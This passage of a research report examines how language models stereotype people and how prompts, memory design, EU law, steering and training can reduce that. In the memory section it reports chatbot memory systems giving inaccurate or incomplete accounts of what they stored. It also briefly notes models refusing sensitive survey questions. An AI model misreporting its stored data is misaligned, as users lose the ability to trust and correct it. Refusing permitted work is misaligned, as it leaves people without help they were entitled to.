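The avoid rates, in contrast, make the models look better than they are. Varadarajan and colleagues describe this rate as resistance to stereotypes, but GPT-5.2 already scored 47.3% when it was told nothing about the user. Most of its score for people who had left a custom behind came from giving the advice it would have given anyone.

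## Can better context, instructions and rules prevent caricature?

Developers and researchers can change how a model portrays people without changing the model. They can reword the prompt, give the model better information, or let users correct what a chatbot has saved. Laws can also limit what companies infer about people. Most changes to prompts take almost no effort, but some popular ones barely work.

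### Describing someone without a label

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz and colleagues tested whether the form of a persona prompt affects how much a model stereotypes. They used five open models and 15 groups, formed by combining five races or ethnicities with three genders. Some prompts assigned the persona directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), and others asked the model to "think of" such a person. A third format imitated an interview in which the interviewee had already answered questions about race and gender. The researchers also varied how they signalled the group, using an ordinary label, a category from a form, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

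In all five models, names and interviews led to the fewest marked words. For example, the models wrote less about "resilience" when playing Black personas. The largest effect was on which language the models wrote in. When an English prompt asked the larger OLMo model to "think of" a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English. When the same labels were used in an interview, all of its self-descriptions were in English. The small Llama model was an exception and still switched language in 12.6% of its interviews with Hispanic personas.

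It isn't clear why interviews help. Perhaps a prompt like "You are a Hispanic woman" makes the identity look like the point of the task, while in an interview it is one answer among others.

The improvement was much smaller when the personas answered 100 survey questions. The researchers measured how far the model's answers would have to shift along the scale to match the real group's. For the best model, interviews with labels reduced this distance from 0.14 to 0.12, while interviews with names left it at 0.14. The distance for random answers was 0.25. When results were averaged across all formats, two of the larger models did worse than random answers, largely because they were far too certain. Llama 3.3 70B gave a single answer a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases.

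A name can remove stereotyped language without making the persona's opinions more accurate. A name is also a weaker cue than a group label, so part of the improvement may come from the model failing to identify the group.

Names also carry stereotypes. In the tests with chatbot users, one surname associated with Black Americans produced "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a history enthusiast from Paris. The researchers avoided first names because using them to signal gender could misgender people and exclude those who are non-binary. The interview format has fewer drawbacks and adds only a few lines to the prompt.

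### Values in place of demographics

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, describe simulated people by their values instead of their age or nationality. Their method has four steps:

1. They sample real respondents to the World Values Survey in the target country and take each person's answers to the ten questions behind the two-score map of values.
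2. A language model writes a sentence beginning with "You" for every possible answer to those questions. Each respondent's ten answers then become a ten-sentence persona.
3. Another model receives the persona and a different survey question. The researchers record the probability it gives to each answer.
4. They average these probabilities over all the personas from the country.

They tested 12 models on 35 questions in ten countries. Nine of the countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, lie at the edges of the map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the national averages better than prompts with only a country or a demographic profile. The gains were largest for countries that the other prompts portrayed inaccurately, such as Ghana. Each persona needs its own query, but a fairly small sample of personas produced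 most of the improvement.

Turning the answers into sentences also worked better than giving the model the raw answers as examples. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that raw answers worked better than a narrative summary, though they were predicting individuals.

The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the ten questions behind the map include how important God is in the person's life, and the test questions include how important religion is. The method might do worse on subjects less related to those ten questions, such as a new product. The method also requires a survey of the country, so it can't help with populations nobody has surveyed.

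Even with value personas, the answers varied much less than real people's. Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, but it also tends to pull the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues prevent this with a second adjustment:

*q<sub>k</sub>* ∝ *p<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup> × e<sup>*β r<sub>k</sub>*</sup>

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's original probability for answer *k*, *r<sub>k</sub>* is the answer's position on the scale, *T* is the temperature, and *q<sub>k</sub>* is the new probability, rescaled so that all the new probabilities sum to 1. The method sets *β* to keep the average answer the same. The table shows an invented example with *T* = 2, which requires a *β* of about −0.18.

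| Answer | Original | Temperature only | With both adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 81% | 56% | 57% |
| 3 | 9% | 19% | 16% |
| 4 | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| Average | 2.02 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The researchers chose the temperature for each question using real people's answers to all the other questions. The adjusted answers varied about as much as human ones, and their averages were no less accurate.

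This corrects the amount of disagreement but doesn't identify who disagrees. In the example, the share of people answering 4 rises from 1% to 4%, but nothing about the persona explains why. That may be fine for estimating how divided a country is, but it doesn't help us understand the minority.

### Telling a model not to stereotype

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction such as "avoid stereotypes", but the evidence that this works is poor. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on three small open models. The models answered on behalf of 100 people from Understanding Society, a British survey that has followed the same households for years.

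The researchers measured the mismatch between simulated and real answers with a score called KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The table compares a demographic profile alone, the profile with an instruction against stereotyping, and the profile with the person's recorded life events.

| Model | Profile | With instruction | With life events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.15 | 8.15 | 4.93 |
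| Ministral 3 8B | 6.83 | 8.77 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.32 | 6.02 | 3.77 |

The instruction made the match worse in all three models. It also made the variety within groups less realistic in two of them and barely improved it in the third. These differences may look larger than they are, because KL divergence rises sharply when a model never gives an answer that some people choose. The experiment also tested only one version of the instruction, and a different one might do better. Still, the results give no reason to expect this kind of instruction to help much.

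The life events helped considerably, but they made Llama take about four and a half times as long per question. When the model was given only a few events, randomly chosen ones did nearly as well as ones selected for relevance to the question. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving each simulated person something different to respond to.

Abels and colleagues also compared more than a dozen prompts telling a model to answer as someone from a given country. One of them included "Avoid stereotypes or idealized portrayals". The choice of prompt made only a modest difference, and the best one had no such warning.

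A more specific instruction did help in the same study. The usual prompt for writing the value personas' sentences told the model to avoid particular assumptions. For example, a sentence about someone who voted shouldn't imply that they care a lot about politics. Sentences written without this instruction led to significantly larger errors. Perhaps a model can follow a warning about a particular inference more easily than a general request to be fair.

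*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) provides similar evidence. It describes a system that rewrites messages to chatbots in the style of invented users, to make training data more varied. The system's prompt says "Do NOT exaggerate or caricature the persona" and asks for one or two stylistic elements at most. That sentence clearly wasn't enough, because greetings, slang and emoji still appeared several times more often in the rewrites than in real users' messages. The researchers didn't test the sentence on its own.

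They then tried a more concrete rule, which listed six kinds of marker, such as emoji and sign-offs, and allowed at most two per message. Another language model judged that 88–89% of messages written with the rule sounded like a real person rather than a caricature, compared with 83–84% of those written without it and 94% of real users' messages. However, the rule also reduced the share of rewrites that convincingly adopted the persona's style, from 63–65% to 53–58%.

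However, models may not be good judges of this. In a separate test, they classified 83–89% of the system's rewrites as human writing, but a small group of human raters did so only 59% of the time.

Doan and colleagues also removed one stereotype by no longer letting the model choose each persona's job. In early versions, the most common jobs for Swiss personas were watchmaker and software engineer. The researchers now draw each job at random from a list, regardless of country, and the model fills in the rest. This also erases real differences, since some countries do have more farmers than others. Drawing jobs from each country's employment statistics would avoid both problems.

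Giving the model itself a kinder personality is a less direct approach. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested it on three models with questions the text doesn't answer, such as which of two people, one rich and one poor, stole something, so the correct response is "unknown". A score of 100 means the model always blames the person the stereotype suggests, and 0 means it makes no mistakes or its mistakes don't favour the stereotype.

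Without an assigned personality, GPT-4o-mini had a bias score of 0 on race and gender, but 70 on physical appearance and about 47 on social class. Changing its personality did not reliably lower such scores and often raised them. When the models wrote freely, a personality could make their tone warmer toward everyone, but it did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. In an earlier experiment that Feng and colleagues cite, models told to be agreeable or honest showed less bias, though some of the apparent improvement came from excessive flattery.

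### What a chatbot saves, shows and asks

A chatbot's picture of its user can also go wrong after the prompt, when the chatbot fills in missing details. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented user, such as an occupation and a hobby. The models then did six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's apartment.

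Another model, which agreed with a human's judgements 95% of the time, checked the resulting claims about the user. It classed 35% to 49% of the claims as stereotypes or inventions, depending on which model had made them. The share was 58% for the apartment and 27% for the gift, which a model can often base on a stated hobby. Inventions were about three times as common as stereotypes.

When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer about the user and link each point to evidence, only 0.7–4.6% of the inferences were wrong. This suggests that asking for evidence makes models more careful, but the comparison is uneven because a model listing inferences can stop when it runs out of evidence, while a model describing an apartment it knows nothing about has to invent details.

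A better response to "describe my apartment" is to ask what it looks like. None of these studies tests that approach, which would require an extra message from the user and could become annoying. Asking makes most sense when the answer would change the advice. Before writing an exercise plan for someone with grandchildren, a chatbot could ask how fit they are and whether they have any injuries, instead of guessing their age. Where asking is impractical, a system can keep several possibilities open, as the method with seven interpretations of a shopper did.

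Guesses do more harm if the chatbot saves them. In a small pilot with two invented users, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125, partly because the instructions told the models to preserve earlier attributes. GPT-5.5 also kept "urban professional lifestyle" for one user even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. Keeping a guess that the user has contradicted is close to stereotyping.

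Sun and colleagues recommend labelling every saved item as something the user stated, an inference with a link to its evidence, or a claim with no evidence. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, recommends showing users' own statements separately from the system's interpretations and letting users edit both. Both ideas are sensible, but neither study tests whether they reduce stereotyping.

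A chatbot could also check its own guesses before saving them. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, most models were fairly good at identifying which of their own answers contained the most unsupported claims. Their estimates of their overall rate of unsupported claims were much less useful for comparing models. Qwen3 8B classed only 13% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest figure of any model, while the outside judge classed 49% of them as unsupported, the highest.

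Users are probably better placed to correct a profile, if they can see it. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) said they had little control over what chatbots remembered and wanted to decide what to save. One had to start over in a new environment because the chatbot kept changing code to fit an old requirement.

Asking the chatbot to fix its memory is unreliable. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems and found that requests to delete or edit memories "usually fail". The systems could also give an incomplete or inaccurate account of what they had stored. A page where users can read and delete each note themselves, like ChatGPT's, is therefore safer.

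Even with a good page, users may leave flattering errors in place, and deleting a note doesn't stop a model from making the same guess in the next conversation. Users can reveal less, for instance with the rewriting tool described earlier, but then the chatbot has less information when personal details matter.

### What European law covers

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about identifiable people, which normally includes the notes attached to someone's chatbot account. It gives extra protection to *special categories* of data, including health, racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

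This protection can extend to inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can infer the person's orientation from the name. By the same logic, a note that someone wants recipes for breaking the Ramadan fast might count as data about religion, even if it never mentions Islam.

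Most of the traits in this report, including personality, age, gender and occupation, fall outside these categories and get only the GDPR's ordinary protection. A company needs a legal basis for storing "User is an introvert", and the user can ask to see the note and have it corrected if it is wrong. But it is hard to prove that someone isn't an introvert. The law also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, but only those with legal or similarly serious effects. Rejecting a job application could qualify, but recommending knitting to an older woman would not.

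The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions personality more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned three relevant practices:

- scoring people over time on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context;
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or their personality traits;
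- using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation.

Ordinary chatbots can do a lot of profiling without breaching these bans. Guessing a user's religion from the content of typed messages doesn't involve biometrics, though the GDPR may still apply. Choosing a tone of voice for a supposed introvert isn't social scoring in this sense. A stereotyped portrait of an imaginary Swiss person can be unfair to Swiss people, but it usually doesn't involve anyone's personal data.

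Both laws may change, because the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to them in November 2025 to reduce costs for businesses (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Member states agreed their position on the data protection part on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. If that definition survives, people should keep their right to see and correct what a chatbot has saved about them. That right will still be much harder to use against a guess that exists only in the model's internal activity and disappears when the conversation ends.

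## Can the model itself be changed to stereotype less?

Besides writing better prompts, developers can reduce some stereotypes by training the model further or by *steering* it, which means adjusting its internal activity while it runs. But a model that learns to ignore every difference between groups makes new mistakes.

### Steering toward what the user said

Neplenbroek and colleagues steered three small models in conversations where users stated one identity and then discussed things associated with another group. They reused their linear probes, which score each identity by how well the model's internal activity *h* matches a set of weights *w*. To steer a model, the researchers:

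1. took the weights for the identity the user had stated, such as "male";
2. multiplied them by a number *N*, which sets the strength;
3. added the result to the internal activity in ten of the model's later layers, so that *h* became *h* + *Nw*;
4. asked a question that depended on the user's identity and checked which group the answer mentioned.

The third step always raises the probe's score for the stated identity, but a higher score doesn't guarantee a different answer. The table therefore gives the percentage of answers that mentioned only the stated identity. The questions were indirect, such as a request for a story about the user.

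| Model | Stated identity | Topics associated with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Man | Women | 46% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 | Black | Asian people | 50% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 | Woman | Men | 54% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 | Hispanic | Black people | 88% | 75% |
| OLMo 2 | White | Asian people | 15% | 89% |

Steering usually helped a lot. The decline for Hispanic users may not be a real failure, because Llama sometimes replied to them in Spanish, which the researchers' keyword search couldn't detect.

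The researchers didn't separately measure how much quality the models lost. They chose the strength, *N*, by looking at the quality of the answers. In their examples from Gemma, a story about a male user is fluent at 200, the chosen strength, but contains phrases like "working son" at 500. At higher strengths, the model repeats itself endlessly.

The user had talked about hobbies such as designing clothes, but the fluent story about his favourite hobby has him growing vegetables. The test still counts this as a success because the story gets his gender right. Strong steering toward "man" might also bring in stereotypes about men, which this test wouldn't detect.

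The biggest limitation is that steering requires a stated identity. When users hadn't given one, the researchers steered toward the probe's "no information" category, and this mostly failed. After stereotypically Hispanic topics, the share of Llama's indirect answers that referred to the user as Hispanic rose from 34% to 42% with steering. Most people don't tell a chatbot their race, so the method doesn't yet help in the most common situation.

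### Training on survey answers

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model permanently. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven small open models on the World Values Survey answers of 2,012 people in Singapore. Each training example paired one of 214 questions with an instruction to answer as a typical member of a group, such as Buddhist women. The group's most common answer was treated as correct.

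The researchers trained the models on examples covering 50 groups, then tested them on 48 others that combined the same traits in new ways. For instance, the models had trained on ethnicity and religion separately but not on Chinese Buddhists. Average accuracy on the new groups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4.1 without this training.

The new groups overlapped with the groups used in training. Chinese Buddhists, for example, had already contributed to the training answers for Chinese people and for Buddhists. The test also reused the 214 training questions, and on 49 of them every group had the same most common answer. A model could therefore improve considerably just by learning what Singaporeans in general think. Testing the models on questions they hadn't trained on would better show whether they had learned how the groups differ.

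The benefit of fine-tuning mostly disappeared when the models answered in their own words. Fine-tuning raised their success rate on expressing the right values by only 2.2 percentage points, based on another model's comparison of their answers with GPT-4.1's.

Fine-tuning did reduce or end the models' refusals to answer. Before training, some had refused up to 6.7% of the questions, typically those on sensitive subjects such as homosexuality. Similarly, role-play models sometimes refuse to portray unusual people.

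### Who gained least

Which group improved least depends on how we measure accuracy. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the share of correct answers rose least for Malays aged 55 to 64. It rose by 15.5 points from a low 39.7%, while the biggest gains were 20.7 points. But if we measure how far wrong the answers were, they improved least for Chinese people aged 16 to 24, whom the models had portrayed best to begin with. Among groups defined by ethnicity and religion, the share of correct answers rose most for Indian Hindus and least for Chinese Protestants and Chinese people with no religion.

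Tan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning narrowed the gap between groups in accuracy but widened the gap in the size of errors. The second claim is doubtful because they divided the gap by the worst group's error. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the average error fell from 31% to 22% of the scale's length for the worst group, and from 23% to 15% for the best. The absolute gap shrank slightly, from 8.1 to 7.0 points, but grew relative to the worst group's error. Older Malays are still portrayed less accurately than young Chinese people, but fine-tuning didn't clearly make this worse.

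A more serious problem is that training on each group's most common answer teaches a model that everyone in the group gives that answer. In the earlier example, the model would answer as if all farmers opposed the wind farm, though 45% don't. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest training on the full spread of answers instead. Until someone does that, this kind of fine-tuning may make a model more accurate about a group's average while losing the differences among its members.

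### Training on conversations

A chatbot needs to learn about one person, so developers can instead train it to use evidence from that person's conversations. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for this, with 1,000 simulated users and more than 20,000 preferences. Most of the preferences come up in passing. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions what they like to eat.

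Some preferences fit a stereotype of the user, some go against one, and others are neutral. To check the first two kinds, the researchers showed a model each preference by itself and had it guess what sort of person would hold it. If the preference is stereotypical, the model should guess someone like the user. If it is anti-stereotypical, the model should guess someone quite different.

The questions come at the end of a long conversation history. In the multiple-choice version, all four answers are reasonable but only one suits the user. Six OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5, averaged 48.9% accuracy on stereotypical preferences, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on anti-stereotypical ones. All the preferences had come up in the conversations, so the models seem to have relied partly on what people similar to the user usually like. They got only 17.5% right when the preference belonged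 to someone else, such as whoever wrote a message the user had pasted in.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on similar questions about other simulated users. They first trained it briefly on example answers, then used *reinforcement learning*. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training made answers with above-average scores more likely. Four fifths of the questions were multiple choice, which a program can mark. Three copies of a GPT-5 model judged the answers to the rest.

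In another version, the model didn't reread the whole history to answer a question. It read the history in chunks and rewrote a short memory after each one:

*M<sub>i</sub>* = *f*(*C<sub>i</sub>*, *M*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

Here *f* is the model, *C<sub>i</sub>* is the new chunk, *M*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the old memory and *M<sub>i</sub>* is the new one. The model had to select what to keep before it received the question, and it got a reward if the final memory led to a good answer.

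| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, short memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

Beating GPT-5-Chat is impressive for such a small model, though it had been trained on 18,000 questions of the same kind. The short memory is in plain language, so a user could read and correct it.

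But these overall scores don't show that the model stereotypes less. It could have improved equally on all three kinds of preference and kept the 16-point gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones. The size of that gap after training matters most here. GPT-5 also generated the users and their conversations, and real people may reveal their tastes less clearly.

### Keeping the minority's answers

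Post-training tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces much of this to the standard formula for preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The formula includes a penalty, with strength *β*, that keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

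Suppose that a share *p* of people prefer one answer, the rest prefer another, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. Slocum and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model would give the two answers in the ratio

(*p* / (1 − *p*))<sup>1/*β*</sup>

Developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the exponent is 10. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, the ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 4<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about a million to one. The model then almost never gives the minority's answer, even though the training data accurately represented it.

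The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and also keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues separate these two effects, so that developers can set the strength of the reward for variety, *α*, independently. In this example, the exponent then becomes 1/*α*. The table shows how often the model would give the majority's answer.

| Strength of the reward for variety (*α*) | If 80% prefer it | If 55% prefer it |
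|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the same as standard training with *β* = 0.1) | 99.9999% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 55% |

At *α* = 1, the model's answers match people's preferences exactly. The researchers got the best results from an intermediate value, because too much variety lowered quality. Raters also disagreed on 37% of the pairs in the dataset, and some of that disagreement is noise, such as careless clicks, rather than minority views.

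In a test of the method, versions of Mistral 7B wrote 100 short stories about a doctor and a family member. After standard training, the model kept using the same name, gender and relative. Raising the temperature made the stories more varied but filled them with non-words. The new method also made them more varied, with much less damage to the text. Temperature affects each word separately, whereas this method changes how likely whole answers are.

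Other researchers change which answers count as good during training. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes methods that record a tie when people like two answers about equally, so the model doesn't learn to avoid one of them. This could suit descriptions of people, since a nurse who boxes may be as good a character as a more stereotypical nurse. The method in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) rewards a set of answers both for quality and for differing in meaning.

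The loss of variety may also be less severe than it looks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that preference-trained models retain more variety than other models if we count only high-quality answers.

More variety would help with flattening, but it wouldn't make portraits accurate. For example, a model could give the doctors it describes a hundred different names and still describe every Swiss doctor as loving fondue.

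### When the correction goes too far

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot generated pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range would be wrong. Showing a range makes sense for a prompt like "a nurse", but is historically inaccurate for "a German soldier in 1943".

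Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, attribute this to how researchers define fairness. Of the 37 fairness tests for language models they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault, so a model could get a perfect score on those by ignoring groups altogether.

They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test for the opposite problem as well. In half of them, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats the groups the same. One question is about an American shop that bans headwear at work. The shop can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab.

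*Difference awareness* is the share of real differences that a model recognises. *Contextual awareness* is a check on models that see differences everywhere:

*A* / (*A* + *W*)

Here *A* is the number of real differences the model identified, and *W* is the number of times it distinguished between groups it should have treated the same. If a model identifies 800 of 1,000 real differences but also makes 800 false distinctions, its difference awareness is 0.8 and its contextual awareness is 0.5.

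GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either of these measures. Instructions to be unbiased nearly always lowered difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that they weren't.

The same thing happens with newer models. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on four of the question sets, including one about whether to make extra efforts to recruit Black or white Americans into particular jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna initially recognised 77% of the cases that the test counts as calling for a distinction. After follow-up prompts, most of which told it to remove bias or avoid stereotypes, it recognised 25% on average.

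Zhang and colleagues also had the models decide whether group membership was relevant before answering. With this method, GPT-5.6-Luna recognised 90% of the differences, but it decided that groups mattered in 97% of cases, when the right figure was 50%. Its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%.

These scores depend on the values built into the test as well as the model's abilities. The recruitment questions rest on the assumption that a group's underrepresentation in a desirable job justifies extra help, which many people dispute. A model that answers "no extra effort is needed" may be applying a different view of fairness rather than missing a fact. The legal questions are less open to this objection. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the parts of the test that suit their purpose instead of averaging them all.

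### Why equal treatment can't be the only target

A chatbot helping a manager choose a software engineer shouldn't base its advice on the candidates' ethnicity. But if someone asks who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party, a good answer distinguishes a Lakota tribal member, whose culture uses war bonnets, from a white American. If developers train a model to treat all groups the same, it will get the party question wrong, and if they train it to look for differences, it may get the hiring question wrong. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, a model that always followed either rule would get at most half right.

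The subject alone doesn't determine which rule applies. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the software engineer with a director of religious education at a Catholic diocese, which may prefer to hire a Catholic. The researchers trained small models to recognise which questions require attention to group differences. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions where groups should be treated the same, on which accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%. Accuracy stayed at about 65% on questions where differences mattered.

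So the untrained model's main error in this test was to flag relevant differences where there were none. This seems to conflict with the other two studies, which found a tendency to ignore differences. But in this test the model had to identify whether a question involved group differences instead of answering it. It may be easier to detect that a question mentions two religions than to judge whether religion should affect the answer.

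The training also made some of the model's explanations more offensive, even as its decisions improved. Its answer that the diocese could prefer a Catholic was correct, but the explanation it gave was that Catholics "possess superior moral understanding". A developer who checked only the decisions would have missed this new stereotype. Pan and colleagues found such cases and removed nearly three quarters of them by retraining the model on better explanations.

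The improvement on the multiple-choice questions may be partly memorisation. Wang and colleagues intended their questions for testing, not training, and many are rewordings of the same few scenarios. But the trained model's share of appropriate answers also rose from 39.8% to 77.5% on 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, so it probably learned something more general.

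When a model simulates people, the training target should instead be the real difference between groups, whatever its size. Training the model to answer alike for every group would remove the false gender gap that Occhipinti and colleagues found in ratings of offensive comments, but it would also erase the real gap between Black and white raters.
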